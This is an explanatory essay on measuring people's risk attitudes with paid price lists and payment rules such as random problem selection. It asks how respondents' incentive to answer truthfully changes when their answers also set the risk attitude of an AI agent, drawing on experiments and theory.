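# Truthful reports of risk attitudes when the answers also steer an AI

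## Risk attitudes, and what an AI does with them

Economists usually measure how someone feels about risk by paying that person to choose between gambles. Suppose a researcher gives a respondent, Ana, a sheet with ten rows, which economists call a price list. Each row pairs a safer gamble with a riskier one, and the riskier one improves from row to row. Ana ticks the gamble she prefers in each row. Afterwards the researcher will draw one row at random, play out the gamble she ticked there and pay her what it wins. Her ticks affect nothing else, so she has no reason to tick anything except the gamble she would rather play.

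Before he collects the sheet, the researcher tells Ana that her ticks will also set how much risk an AI takes when it invests money. She might want the AI to be as careful as she is. But she might want it to be more careful, because it will handle larger sums, or bolder, because she regards her own caution as a weakness. In either of these last two cases, she has a reason to change some ticks, and the researcher cannot tell which ticks show her own attitude to risk and which she meant for the AI.

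### Risk attitude as a number

A person's risk attitude is how much expected gain she gives up to avoid uncertainty, or demands before she accepts it. The expected gain of a gamble is the average of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. For instance, an even chance of $3.85 or $0.10 has an expected gain of $1.975. Her certainty equivalent is the sure amount she finds exactly as good as the gamble. If it equals $1.975, she is risk neutral. If it is lower, she is risk averse, and if it is higher, she is risk loving.

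To compare people across many gambles, economists fit a utility function, a formula for how much an amount of money m is worth to someone. A common choice has constant relative risk aversion:

u(m) = m^(1−r) / (1−r), with u(m) = ln m when r = 1.

The risk coefficient r is 0 for a risk-neutral person, negative for a risk-loving one, and higher the more risk averse the person is.

With r = 0 the formula reduces to u(m) = m, so the certainty equivalent of the gamble above is its expected gain, $1.975. With r = 0.5 it becomes u(m) = 2√m. The average utility of the two prizes is 0.5 × 2√3.85 + 0.5 × 2√0.10, or about 2.28, and the sure amount with the same utility is about $1.30. A person with r = 0.5 would therefore give up about 68 cents, or about a third, of the expected gain to avoid the uncertainty.

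The gamble comes from the best-known price list, which Holt and Laury (2002) gave to students and business-school staff at three American universities for *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. Option A pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier Option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. The prizes are the same in every row, but the chance of the higher one rises by a tenth per row. The last column below gives the coefficient of someone who picks Option A down to that row and Option B from there on.

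| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Expected gain of A (safer) | Expected gain of B (riskier) | r if this is the last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.475 | below −0.95 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −0.95 to −0.49 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.225 | −0.49 to −0.15 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.975 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
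| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.725 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 to 1.37 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.475 | above 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | – |

The ranges come from finding the r that makes the two options equally good in each row. In row 5, a risk-neutral person switches to B because its expected value is $1.975, compared with $1.80 for A. A person with r = 0.5 stays with A, because the certainty equivalents are about $1.79 for A and $1.30 for B. The options tie at an r of about 0.41 in row 6 and about 0.68 in row 7, so someone who picks A in row 6 and B in row 7 must have a coefficient between those values. Suppose Ana does this. Her ten ticks would be the same at 0.42 as at 0.67, so if the AI needs a single number, someone else has to pick it from within the range.

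About two thirds of Holt and Laury's respondents made more than four safe choices, which indicates risk aversion. In the first list, 28 of 212 respondents answered inconsistently, going back from B to A at least once.

Measured r can change with the size of the prizes, which is a more awkward finding for anyone who plans to give r to an AI. The formula implies that a person should switch in the same row when every prize on the list is twenty times larger. But when Holt and Laury paid the larger prizes in cash, 84 of 150 respondents became more risk averse and only 20 became less so. Large hypothetical prizes made no significant difference. A coefficient from a list with a top prize of $3.85 describes Ana's attitude to risk at about that scale. An AI that applied it to her pension would probably take more risk than she would.

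Some people's choices fit no value of r. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function for money produces both preferences, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953. The risk coefficient is still a convenient summary, and using one number makes it easy to see what a false answer does. But an AI that follows the coefficient exactly will sometimes choose differently from the person it describes.

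### How the answers reach an AI

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) is the fullest treatment of what an AI should do with a person's risk attitude. It comes from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, with funding from OpenAI, and describes several ways to fit an AI agent, a system that carries out complex actions with little supervision, to its user.

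Developers can give the agent a record of the user's choices to imitate in new situations. They can let the user write instructions, such as a request to book a restaurant and "be risk averse". Or they can collect comparisons ("would you rather have this gamble or that one?"), fit a preference model that predicts the answers, and have the agent pick the option the model scores highest. A formula with one coefficient r, estimated from a price list, is about the simplest preference model. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to let a machine-learning system find the pattern without any fixed theory of risk, because different theories fit different people and the same person differs from one setting to another.

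In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared choices with written instructions as ways to guide an AI, in an online experiment run from February to April 2026. Their 267 respondents first chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs and then wrote a free-form prompt about how they like to choose. Two AI agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then chose for each respondent in 13 new pairs, one given the respondent's earlier choices and the other given the prompt. Either agent's decisions could determine the respondent's bonus, so respondents' stated attitudes to risk guided an AI's choices with real money at stake.

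The respondents also made their own choices in the new pairs. The agent with the choice data matched 74% of these and the agent with the prompt 71%, a small but statistically significant gap. An agent given only two past choices did as well as one given the average prompt. The difficulty seems to lie in writing the prompt, because prompts that an AI wrote for the same task worked about as well as the choice data.

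That seems to conflict with the view of Clatterbuck and colleagues, who judge people's descriptions of their own risk-taking more reliable than their preferences among lotteries. But they were considering mostly hypothetical lotteries and were interested in behaviour across many parts of life. Ellis and Huang used a task with money at stake and tested the agents on lotteries designed to resemble the earlier ones. Neither result shows which kind of report would best guide an agent that invests or books flights.

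Language models do respond to written risk attitudes, though not always sensibly. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested this in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Its instructions expressed each risk attitude as a price for a coin toss, which amounts to a certainty equivalent. The risk-neutral version, for example, told the model that it would pay $5 for a toss worth $0 or $10. A bidder in these auctions does best by bidding what the item is worth to her, whatever her risk attitude. Yet the risk-averse instruction increased the models' average underbidding from 2.67 to 4.71, and the risk-seeking one led Claude to overbid heavily. A respondent who writes "be careful" may therefore get changes in behaviour that no careful person would want.

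Models have default risk attitudes even without instructions. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), Llama scored as rather conservative on an investor questionnaire, Gemini as moderate and GPT as moderately aggressive, and all of them shifted when the researchers assigned a risk tolerance. These defaults also vary less than people's risk attitudes do. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), the spread of fitted risk preferences across agents running on one Llama model was roughly half the human spread. The respondent's report therefore often determines whether an agent takes her kind of risk or the model's.

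Commercial agents already take this sort of direction. On 29 September 2026, Robinhood, an American brokerage with about 29 million customers, announced agents that trade "within the strategy and limits you set" (Robinhood, 2026). Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers give the instructions in plain English and can cap how much the agent trades at a time. Such a cap is a statement about risk, though a crude one.

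### An agent that copies its user, or a tool with a fixed attitude

Ana can gain from answering untruthfully only if the AI uses her answers. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two designs. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy her risk attitude. The developers of an off-the-shelf tool fix or tightly restrict its risk attitude, and the user can at most choose from a menu, as a saver chooses a conservative, moderate or aggressive portfolio.

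Other designs are mixed. Developers can copy the user's attitude but rule out reckless settings, so that a report beyond the limit has no further effect. They can start from a default and let the user's behaviour shift it part of the way. They can also fit the AI to the typical attitude of the user's group, so that her answers have a small effect on a system many others use. All these designs differ in pivotality, meaning how far one respondent's report moves the AI's behaviour. Pivotality is greatest for a pure proxy and zero for a tool with a fixed attitude.

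The case for copying a user's risk attitudes is strongest when she cares about the risks themselves. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious saver whose adviser gambles her retirement money and happens to win. She has lost nothing if she only wanted the money, but if she objects to anyone taking such risks with her savings, the adviser has done something she considers bad even though it paid off. However, someone who always chooses the safe investment will very likely end up with less than a mixed portfolio would have earned. If she knows this about herself, she might ask for an agent that is bolder than she is.

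Ana's own risk coefficient can therefore differ from the one she would like the AI to use. Her true attitude, θ, is the coefficient that describes her choices when nothing else depends on them. Her wanted attitude, t, is the coefficient she would like the AI to act on. Her report, written x when it is a coefficient, is what she gives the researcher. A researcher studying risk attitudes wants to measure θ, but once Ana knows about the AI, she may answer with t in mind.

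### Study payment and influence

What she stands to gain from a report depends on where the answers go. In a payment-only study they affect her earnings and nothing else, as in Holt and Laury's sessions. They can also help to set a shared AI, a system whose risk attitude comes from many people's reports and which acts for or on many people. Or they can adjust a personal agent, which acts for her alone, so that her report may move it a long way and she lives with the result. In all of these cases her total payoff has the same two parts:

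total payoff from a report = study payment + value of influence

The study payment is the money or prizes she expects her answers to earn under the study's rules. The value of influence is what the report's effect on the AI's later behaviour is worth to her, in the same units. This value is zero in a payment-only study. Otherwise, it depends on pivotality and on how much she cares what the AI does. The gain she expects from this influence is her influence incentive.

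A payment rule turns answers into money within a study. It can ensure that no false answer earns more than the true one, a property called payment incentive compatibility. But the rule controls only the study payment, so a false answer could still leave a participant better off overall once an AI acts on it. In a 1979 passage that Holt and Laury quote, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky defended the use of unpaid, hypothetical choices on the assumption that "the subjects have no special reason to disguise their true preferences". An AI that will act on the answers can give subjects such a reason, whether or not the researcher pays them.

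If Ana wants the AI to act as she would, and expects it to take her report at face value, influence over the AI gives her a reason to tell the truth. Her incentive depends on what she believes the AI will do with the report, and such beliefs can be inaccurate. Ellis and Huang asked their respondents which of the two agents should act for them, the one given their choices or the one given their prompt. The share who picked the better performer was not significantly above one half.

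Their experiment also shows that the two parts can affect the same person's answers to very different degrees. A respondent's choices in the first 13 pairs could earn her money only through the agent that learned from them, and she knew this when she made them. Her own choices in the later pairs could pay her directly. Ellis and Huang also used these later choices to score the agents, but did not tell her, because if she had known, she might have picked whatever made an agent look accurate.

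## Choosing a payment rule that rewards true choices

The researcher controls only one of the two parts of Ana's payoff, the study payment. Paying her for every choice she makes usually distorts her answers when there are several questions, even in a study with no AI.

### Paying for every answer

*ExpEcon Methods* (Healy, 2026), a set of lecture slides on incentives in experiments, describes a study that first gives each subject $100 to split with a stranger and then presents a short version of Holt and Laury's price list. If the researcher pays for every decision, a subject who keeps $90 starts the price list $90 richer and may therefore mind small risks less. Economists call this a wealth effect.

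Suppose Ana's risk coefficient is 0.5 and applies to all the money she takes home. If she takes home nothing else, she chooses the safer gamble in row 5 of the full list. If she is already taking home $90, the riskier gamble is worth about $1.97 to her and the safer one $1.80, so she chooses the riskier one. Although her coefficient is still 0.5, her answers make her look close to risk neutral.

Paying for every choice also creates a portfolio effect. Gambles are less risky together than alone because a low payoff from one tends to be offset by a higher payoff from another. If Ana faced the row 5 choice ten times, with a separate draw and payment each time, ten riskier gambles would be worth about $19.26 to her and ten safer ones about $17.99. She would choose the riskier option every time, though she would refuse it in a single play.

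The statistician Leonard Savage described the general problem in 1954. In his example, a hot man prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. Once he has chosen the swim and is entitled to it, a choice between the shower and the beer is really a choice between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. Paying for every answer works only if a person's favourites from the separate questions always make up her favourite bundle, which is often not the case for risky choices.

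### Drawing one question at random

Savage credited his colleague W. Allen Wallis with the remedy that economists now call random problem selection. Ana's price list already used it. She answers every question, knowing that the researcher will roll a die to pick one and pay her only for her choice on that question. She therefore never holds two gambles at once or carries winnings from one question to the next.

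For a long time, researchers had no agreed payment rule. Healy counted 59 experiments in leading journals as of 2011. Of the 32 with more than one task, 18 paid for every task and 8 paid for one task drawn at random.

In *Incentives in Experiments*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) worked out when the random draw rewards true choices. Their model starts with a set of objects, which can be sums of money, gambles or anything else a researcher might hand over. Each question offers some of these objects, and Ana picks one on her sheet. The payment rule determines which object she gets for each possible die roll. By filling in the sheet, she therefore chooses a package, such as "this gamble if the die shows 1, that one if it shows 2".

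The researcher wants to learn how Ana ranks the objects, but what she writes on her sheet depends on how she ranks the packages. If nothing connects the two rankings, no payment rule for two or more questions can guarantee true answers. Azrieli and colleagues connect them by assuming monotonicity, which means that Ana prefers one package to another if it gives her something at least as good on every roll and something better on at least one.

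Given monotonicity, payment incentive compatibility comes down to a condition that Healy calls "truth dominates lies". On every roll, the true sheet must pay an object that Ana likes at least as much as what a false sheet would pay. For each false sheet there must also be a roll on which the true one pays something she likes better. (This is slightly stricter than asking that no lie earns more, since a lie that earned exactly as much would leave the researcher unsure what he had measured.)

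Random problem selection meets the condition. Ana truly prefers the safer Option A in rows 1 to 6 of Holt and Laury's list and the riskier Option B from row 7. Suppose she considers pretending to be bolder by switching to B in row 5.

| Row drawn | True sheet pays | False sheet pays | What the lie does for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Option A | Option A | nothing |
| 5 | Option A | Option B | gives her the gamble she likes less |
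| 6 | Option A | Option B | gives her the gamble she likes less |
| 7 to 10 | Option B | Option B | nothing |

The lie never helps her and sometimes hurts her. This is true whatever her reason for preferring A in row 5, and however likely she thinks each row is to be picked, as long as every row has some chance of being picked.

Azrieli and colleagues also asked which other rules would work, and to answer this they needed the idea of a surely identified set. A set of objects is surely identified if Ana's true answers reveal her favourite object in it, whatever her preferences are. This holds exactly when every pair of objects in the set appears together in some question that offers only objects from the set. For example, if a researcher asks Ana to choose between x and y, between y and z, and between x and z, then the set of all three is surely identified, because her answers reveal her favourite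 even though no question offered all three.

A rule uses random set selection if it ties each die roll to a surely identified set and pays the favourite that her answers reveal there. For people with no exact ties between objects, the theorem says that a rule is incentive compatible under monotonicity if and only if:

- it uses random set selection;
- the sets tied to the die rolls are enough to pin down her choice in every question, so that no answer is idle;
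- a sheet that fits no ranking at all (x over y, y over z, but z over x) earns a package that no consistent sheet would earn.

In most experiments this leaves very little choice of payment rule. No question in a price list compares two of the riskier gambles, so the only surely identified sets are the questions themselves and single objects. A die roll tied to a single object gives the participant a fixed payment, such as $10, whatever she answered. Random problem selection, with or without added fixed payments, is therefore the only rule that works for everyone whose preferences are monotone.

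The answer changes a little if subjects accept the stated odds of the die. In the example with x, y and z, a rule could pay Ana's favourite with a 60% chance and her second choice with a 40% chance. No draw among the sets would produce those odds, yet any consistent lie would shift some chance from a better object to a worse one. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2019), in *Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries*, found that such extra rules exist but have few uses. They also note that their theory leaves out mistakes and random choice, which matter a good deal in practice.

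### People who merge the draw with the gambles

Some people may violate monotonicity. Healy gives an example that goes back to a 1986 article by Charles Holt. Let L be a gamble with a 50% chance of $3 and a 50% chance of nothing. Ana chooses between L and $1, then between L and $2. She is paid for only one of these choices, and each is equally likely to be picked. She truly prefers $2 to L and L to $1.

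If she answers truthfully, she picks L and then $2. Counting the draw and the gamble together, she has a 25% chance of $3, a 50% chance of $2 and a 25% chance of nothing. If she lies on the first question and takes the $1, she has an even chance of $1 or $2, so she cannot leave with nothing.

Someone who maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the prizes, would never gain from that lie. But many people seem to give probabilities a weight that differs from their size. Rank-dependent utility is a theory that allows for this. With the prizes listed from best to worst, the value of a gamble is

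U = Σ u(xᵢ) × [w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)],

where w converts the chance of winning at least a given prize into a weight. For a simple case, let u(x) = x and let w turn 25%, 50% and 75% into 0.25, 0.40 and 0.55, with certainty still counting as 1. This person puts a high premium on being sure of something.

- L alone is worth 3 × 0.40 = 1.20, so it does lie between $1 and $2.
- The true answers are worth 3 × 0.25 + 2 × (0.55 − 0.25) = 1.35.
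- The false answers are worth 2 × 0.40 + 1 × (1 − 0.40) = 1.40.

So Ana does better by claiming to prefer $1 to L, and the researcher concludes that she is more risk averse than she is.

In 1987, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra raised a similar objection to the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which asks for a price instead of a choice. Ana states the lowest sum she would accept for a gamble. The researcher then draws a random sum. If it is below her price, she plays the gamble, and otherwise she receives the sum. This amounts to random problem selection on a long list of questions ("the gamble or $1.00?", "the gamble or $1.01?"). Her price marks the question at which she switches from the gamble to the money.

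The objection mattered because it could explain why many people choose gamble A over gamble B yet put a higher price on B. Psychologists had found these reversals, and two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, found them again in 1979 when they paid subjects by the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. The reversals seemed to show that people had no stable preferences. Karni and Safra showed that someone with rank-dependent utility could consistently prefer A to B and still do best by stating a lower price for A. They proved that only expected utility maximisation rules out reversals in every such experiment, and many researchers concluded that random problem selection also works only if people maximise expected utility.

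That conclusion is too strong, because both objections assume that Ana reduces compound lotteries, meaning that she multiplies out the die roll and the gamble and treats them as a single gamble. Brown and Healy (2018) explain why this matters in *Separated Decisions*. Suppose she prefers gamble l to gamble k. By monotonicity, she prefers a package that pays l on some rolls and a third gamble h on the rest to the same package with k in place of l. If she also reduces compound lotteries, she must prefer the single gamble that mixes l with h to the one that mixes k with h. This is the independence axiom, the core of expected utility. So a person who reduces and violates expected utility must also violate monotonicity, but a person who does not reduce can violate expected utility and still satisfy monotonicity, which gives her every reason to answer truthfully.

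The payment rule still rewards true choices under several rival theories of risky choice. In one family, people first replace each gamble with its certainty equivalent and only then think about the die. In the original version of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people ignore whatever two options have in common, which here is the die roll. Some evidence also suggests that reduction is rare. In an experiment by Yoram Halevy (2007) that Healy reports, subjects valued bets on several urns, and only 17% gave the one-stage and two-stage versions the same value. Nearly all of those subjects also treated known and unknown odds alike, as standard theory requires, so very few combined reduction with a departure from standard theory. However, Halevy paid for all four valuations, so his data rest on an assumption of the same kind.

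### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Random problem selection also requires that Ana's answers do not change which questions she faces. Adaptive studies deliberately break this rule because choosing each question based on earlier answers saves time.

In an example from Healy, Ana picks one of three objects, a, b and c, and then picks again from the remaining two. She likes a best and c least, so her true answers are a and then b. She could instead lie by picking b first and a second. She receives only one of her two picks, chosen at random. If both picks are equally likely to be chosen, either plan gives her an even chance of a or b, so she has no reason to prefer the truthful one. If the second pick is chosen 60% of the time, lying raises her chance of getting a from 40% to 60%.

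Price lists have the same weakness when the researcher stops asking questions early. Suppose a coin toss pays $8 or nothing, and Ana values it at $3. A computer offers her $1 instead of the toss, then $2, and so on up to $7, and stops when she takes the cash. It then draws one of the questions she answered and pays her choice in it. If she is truthful, she stops at $3 and always gets something she values at $3. She does better if she holds out until $4, because she then has a one-in-four chance of $4 and otherwise gets the toss.

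A binary search, which halves the range with each question, is even easier to exploit. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, work through a case with seven amounts. With Ana's numbers, truthful answers lead to offers of $4, $2 and $3, and she takes the $4, the toss and the $3. If she acts as though the toss were worth $5, she is offered $4, $6 and $5, and takes the toss, the $6 and the $5. She does much better this way, and the researcher's estimate of her certainty equivalent is $2 too high.

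One of Echenique and Prasad's solutions is to let people exaggerate and then correct for it. They assume that the researcher knows the general form of the utility function. If the chance that the final cash choice pays falls steeply enough from each offer to the next, a person whose true value matches one of the offers will stop exactly one offer too late, so the researcher subtracts one step. The same payment rule works with a binary search, which needs far fewer questions.

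Making the chance shrink "steeply enough" is difficult in practice. With dollar steps from $0 to $8, the proof needs the chance to shrink by a factor of at least 16 at each offer. By the seventh offer, the cash choice would count less than once in 16 million sessions, so hardly anyone would take that question seriously. The usual equal draw does not come close to meeting the condition. Assuming constant relative risk aversion, it would make holding out for $7 the best choice both for someone who values the toss at $2 and for someone who values it at $4, and no later correction could tell them apart.

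Their more general proposal pays only for the last question, and orders the questions so that Ana cannot get a better outcome by lying. For each possible type of person, the researcher finds the outcome that type likes best. If the types differ in their risk coefficients, this might be a portfolio with a suitable share in stocks. Each question has Ana choose between her previous choice and the next candidate, and she receives her final choice. A lie can only eliminate something she would have liked better. This takes nearly one question per candidate, or about 30 to cover coefficients from −1 to 2 in steps of 0.1. That is manageable for a single number, but the count grows exponentially with the number of things the researcher wants to learn. For beliefs about several possible events, Echenique and Prasad found a faster method, which doesn't eliminate the gain from lying but limits it to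 an amount the researcher sets in advance.

Healy suggests a simpler method that keeps the adaptive questions but bases the payment on a fixed set of questions. In the example with a, b and c, the researcher draws one of the three pairs and gives Ana whichever object her answers imply she would choose from it. If she is truthful, she has a two-thirds chance of getting a and a one-third chance of getting b. If she says b first, those chances are reversed, so lying leaves her worse off. With the coin toss, the researcher draws one of the seven offers before the session. If she pretends that the toss is worth $5, she plays the toss when the draw is $4 and gains nothing at any other amount.

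This keeps the time saved by an adaptive design and restores the guarantee, but the researcher pays for answers he has inferred. If the computer never asks Ana about $6, he has to assume that someone who took $5 would have taken $6 too. Healy knows of only one study, by Ian Krajbich, that has used the method.

### What happens when people answer such questions

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people treat each question as though it were the only one. Brown and Healy recruited 181 students at Ohio State University for an experiment that used a price list with 20 rows. Option A was always an even chance of $10 or $5. Option B paid $15 or nothing, and the chance of $15 rose by five percentage points per row, reaching 70% in row 14.

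One group of 60 knew that a random row would pay. Another 60 saw the same list but knew that only row 14 would pay, so they had no reason to choose anything but what they preferred in that row. Earlier tests had often shown the comparison group only a single question. Their results are hard to interpret because seeing the other rows can change how attractive an option looks, even if the payment rule doesn't distort choices.

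In row 14, 51.7% of the random-payment group chose the riskier option, compared with 70.0% of those who knew that the row would pay (p = 0.041). Brown and Healy then recruited 124 new students and showed each row on a separate screen in random order. In this version, 59.0% of the random-payment group and 55.6% of the other group chose the riskier option, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.70). They suspect that a list encourages people to see all the rows as one big gamble, which is the reduction that causes problems in the theory.

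With about 60 people in each group, a result just below the 5% threshold is only moderate evidence. Researchers also can't correct for the list's effect with a fixed adjustment, because a later study by David Freeman and Guy Mayraz found the opposite effect, with lists making people look less risk averse. On separate screens, about a third of people went back from B to A at least once, compared with 5% on the list. Brown and Healy argue that these inconsistencies are real and that the list hides them. But the inconsistencies make it harder to turn the answers into one coefficient for an AI, and they weaken the assumption behind paying for inferred answers.

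Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, a working paper from the Australian National University, found in a larger test that separate screens were not enough. They recruited 1,003 Americans online, and each made 24 choices in Part A. Subjects knew that Part A and Part B were equally likely to count, and that if Part A counted, one of its choices would be picked at random for payment. Part B repeated one question from Part A. Before answering it, subjects learned which part would count, so half of them knew that this answer alone would determine their bonus.

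The table compares repeated answers under random payment with answers from people who knew the question would pay. It gives the share who took the safer option in the lottery questions and the share who answered correctly in the last question.

| Question | One of 24 may pay | This answer pays |
|---|---|---|
| $5 for sure, or an 80% chance of $7 | 82% | 84% |
| The same choice, but with only a 25% chance of playing it out | 74% | 69% |
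| A 25% chance of $5, or a 20% chance of $7 | 54% | 75% |
| Which of two pictures has more black dots? | 61% | 84% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be chance. The other two are large and highly significant, and they matter for estimating risk coefficients. Someone with constant relative risk aversion is indifferent in both the first and third questions if their coefficient is about 0.34. From the third question alone, a researcher who used random payment would place 54% of people above that value, while a researcher who always paid for the answer would place 75% above it.

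Calford and Chakraborty also found that random payment distorted the relation between answers in five of the six possible pairs of questions. Under random payment, 59% of subjects chose consistently across the sure-thing question and the question with 25% and 20% chances, as expected utility requires. Correcting with the Part B answers raised this to 69%, so random payment had made people look less consistent than they were.

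The dots are a clue to the cause. Everyone would rather earn more money, so nobody had a strategic reason to pick the wrong picture. People looked longer when the answer was sure to pay, with a median time of 57 seconds against 20 in Part A. Subjects who knew that Part B would not pay split almost evenly on both the dots and the third lottery question, as if they were guessing. Random payment may therefore have moved some people part of the way towards guessing, without any of them calculating that a lie would pay. If so, fewer questions and larger prizes would help more than another payment rule.

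Calford and Chakraborty recommend adding their Part B to ordinary studies as a check. It is much cheaper than recruiting a separate group for each question, and its answers did not differ significantly from those of a further 490 people who answered only one question. Such a check seems worth having because earlier studies of random problem selection disagree. Calford and Chakraborty list six that support it, five that count against it and two with mixed results, most of them with small samples.

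### Rules that are truthful in theory but not in behaviour

A payment rule can make answers worse even when it has been proven to reward truthful ones. The clearest case comes from measuring beliefs. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied the binarized scoring rule, which many experimenters regarded as the best available. A subject reports her probability q that the computer has selected a red urn rather than a blue one. She wins $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red and with probability 1 − q² if it is blue.

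If her true belief is π, her chance of winning is highest when she reports q = π, and a false report lowers it by (q − π)². This holds whatever her attitude to risk, because there is only one prize and she simply wants the best chance of getting it. But a small lie barely lowers that chance. If she believes that red has an 80% chance, her chance of winning is 84% if she reports 80%, 83% if she reports 70% and 80% if she reports 60%.

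Danz and colleagues told subjects the true odds, so they knew what an honest report would be. When subjects saw the exact payoffs, many reported something else, usually closer to 50%. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reported an error rate above 40% and found that only 15% of people were always truthful. When the researchers withheld the payoff figures, false reports became much less common and the pull towards 50% disappeared. People understood the question, but the incentives led them to misreport. Compared with an honest report, reporting 70% lowers the chance of winning by five percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue, which looks like a good trade to anyone who does not weight the two outcomes by their probabilities.

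Danz and colleagues propose two tests for any payment rule. Explaining the incentives should make answers more truthful, and most people who see only the payoffs should pick the option that is best for them in theory. The binarized scoring rule failed both tests. Its flaws can also change a study's conclusions. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men were more confident than women only when the payoff figures were hidden.

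Later work has mostly supported them. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias towards the centre. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed other experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs discourage truthful answers. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared such rules online with simply asking people, and found that the theoretically better rules did not always give better data.

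All of this concerns beliefs, and it doesn't show that price lists fail in the same way. A choice between two gambles is far easier to grasp than a pair of squared probabilities. But a small lie loses Ana little in a price list too, because the options in the rows next to her switching point are almost equally good for her. The practical advice for study designers is to tell participants in words that one answer will count, so they should choose in each question as though it were the only one.

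### What the guarantee takes for granted

Researchers can honestly tell subjects to treat each task in isolation only if doing so is best for them. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) makes this point about studies that pay subjects for both a decision and a related belief. Random selection alone is not enough in these studies, because an answer to one question can change what a subject wants to do in the other.

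The theorem of Azrieli and colleagues assumes a similar condition. Ana ranks the objects the researcher might hand her, and she cares about a sheet only for the object it brings her. In the table of die rolls above, the true and false sheets tie in eight rows out of ten because both give her the same gamble. If the sheet also sets how an AI will act, they no longer tie, because the AI would follow a different coefficient for each sheet, whichever row the researcher drew.

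## Comparing the cost of a false answer with the value of influence

Before a study begins, a researcher can estimate how much a respondent would lose by answering falsely and how much the respondent would gain by influencing the AI. The researcher sets the prizes, so he can calculate how much a false answer would reduce the respondent's expected winnings. He has to guess how much the influence is worth to the respondent. The guesses below are illustrative, and some could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but they show which features of a study make lying worthwhile.

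### What a false row costs

Suppose another respondent, Ben, is risk neutral. On Holt and Laury's list he prefers the safer Option A in rows 1 to 4 and the riskier Option B from row 5. To look more cautious, he ticks A in row 5 as well. B's expected gain there is 17.5 cents higher than A's, and the die lands on row 5 one time in ten, so the lie costs him 1.75 cents on average.

| Rows where Ben falsely ticks A | Loss if the die picks the last of them | Average cost of the whole lie | Coefficient his sheet implies |
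|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.5 cents | 1.75 cents | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| 5 and 6 | 51 cents | 6.85 cents | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| 5 to 7 | 84.5 cents | 15.3 cents | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| 5 to 8 | $1.18 | 27.1 cents | 0.97 to 1.37 |
| 5 to 9 | $1.515 | 42.25 cents | above 1.37 |

For 42 cents, Ben can pass as the most risk-averse person the list can detect.

Near Ben's switching point the two options are almost equally good, but B's advantage grows by 33.5 cents with each row. Two false answers therefore cost him about four times as much as one, and three cost about nine times as much. The figures for Ana are similar. If her coefficient is 0.5 and she values each gamble at its certainty equivalent, switching to B in row 5 instead of row 7 costs her 6.3 cents on average.

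Any payment rule that rewards the truth has this property if the payment varies smoothly with the report, because the payment peaks at the truth and a smooth peak is flat at the top. Holt and Laury saw something similar in their sessions. Respondents often began with the easy choices at the top and bottom of the list, and they were more likely to cross out and change the ones near their switching point.

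A simple formula captures the pattern:

cost of a report x ≈ (c/2)(x − θ)²,

where θ is the true attitude and c measures how quickly the cost of lying grows. If x is the middle of the range that Ben's sheet implies, c = 0.45 gives costs of 1.8, 6.7 and 15.3 cents for the first three lies in the table, very close to the exact figures.

### Whether such small losses matter

Economists have long argued about flat payoffs in experiments on first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Subjects bid more than a risk-neutral person should, and many researchers took this as evidence against the simplest theory of bidding. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected that researchers should have measured how much money subjects lost by departing from the predicted bid, rather than how far their bids lay from it. By that standard, he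 concluded, the evidence was too weak to reject the simple models.

Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) replied to Harrison's criticism of their experiments in a paper with the same title as his. They pointed out that Harrison had used median losses, and that a median bid has little chance of winning, so changing it costs almost nothing. The total losses were larger. In one series of experiments, risk-neutral bidding would have earned $48.42 on average, while the subjects earned $22.48. They had also tested whether higher payoffs changed the bids. Tripling the payoffs had no significant effect, and neither did later increases of up to twenty times. If people had overbid only because mistakes cost them little, the higher payoffs should have lowered their bids.

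Their most useful point for a study that steers an AI is theoretical. In standard theory, people choose the option with the highest payoff, however small its advantage. So if the size of a loss affects behaviour, people must care about something besides the money. In an auction, that might be the effort of thinking or the pleasure of winning. For Ben, it might be what the AI does. A loss of 1.75 cents is enough to keep him honest if he cares only about money, but even a slight concern for something else could outweigh it.

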